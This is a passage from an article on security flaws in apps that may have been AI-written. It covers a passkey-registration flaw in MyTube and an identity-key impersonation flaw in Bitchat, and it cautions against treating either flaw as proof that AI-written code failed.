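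The same list includes a flaw in MyTube, an application that lets people log in with a passkey, which is a cryptographic key stored on their device. Someone who had not logged in could gain administrator rights through the page for registering a passkey. Even a cryptographically sound login method provides no protection if the program doesn't control who may register a key. The developers have presumably fixed this flaw too, because the radar covers only vulnerabilities with a published fix.

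The messaging app Bitchat is a better-known case but weaker evidence about AI. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, released it in 2025 and presented it as private and secure. It encrypted messages with standard algorithms, but Hackaday's *This Week In Security* explains that nothing tied a user's identity key to the encryption keys. The security researcher Alex Radocea showed that this allowed one user to impersonate another. According to Futurism, a warning that the app had not had an outside security review appeared only after its launch. Trail of Bits' *Building secure messaging is hard* (2025) judged Radocea's analysis sound, but credited Dorsey with publishing the code and responding to reports. Radocea suspected that Bitchat was vibe-coded, but his suspicion isn't enough to classify the flaw as a failure of AI-written code.
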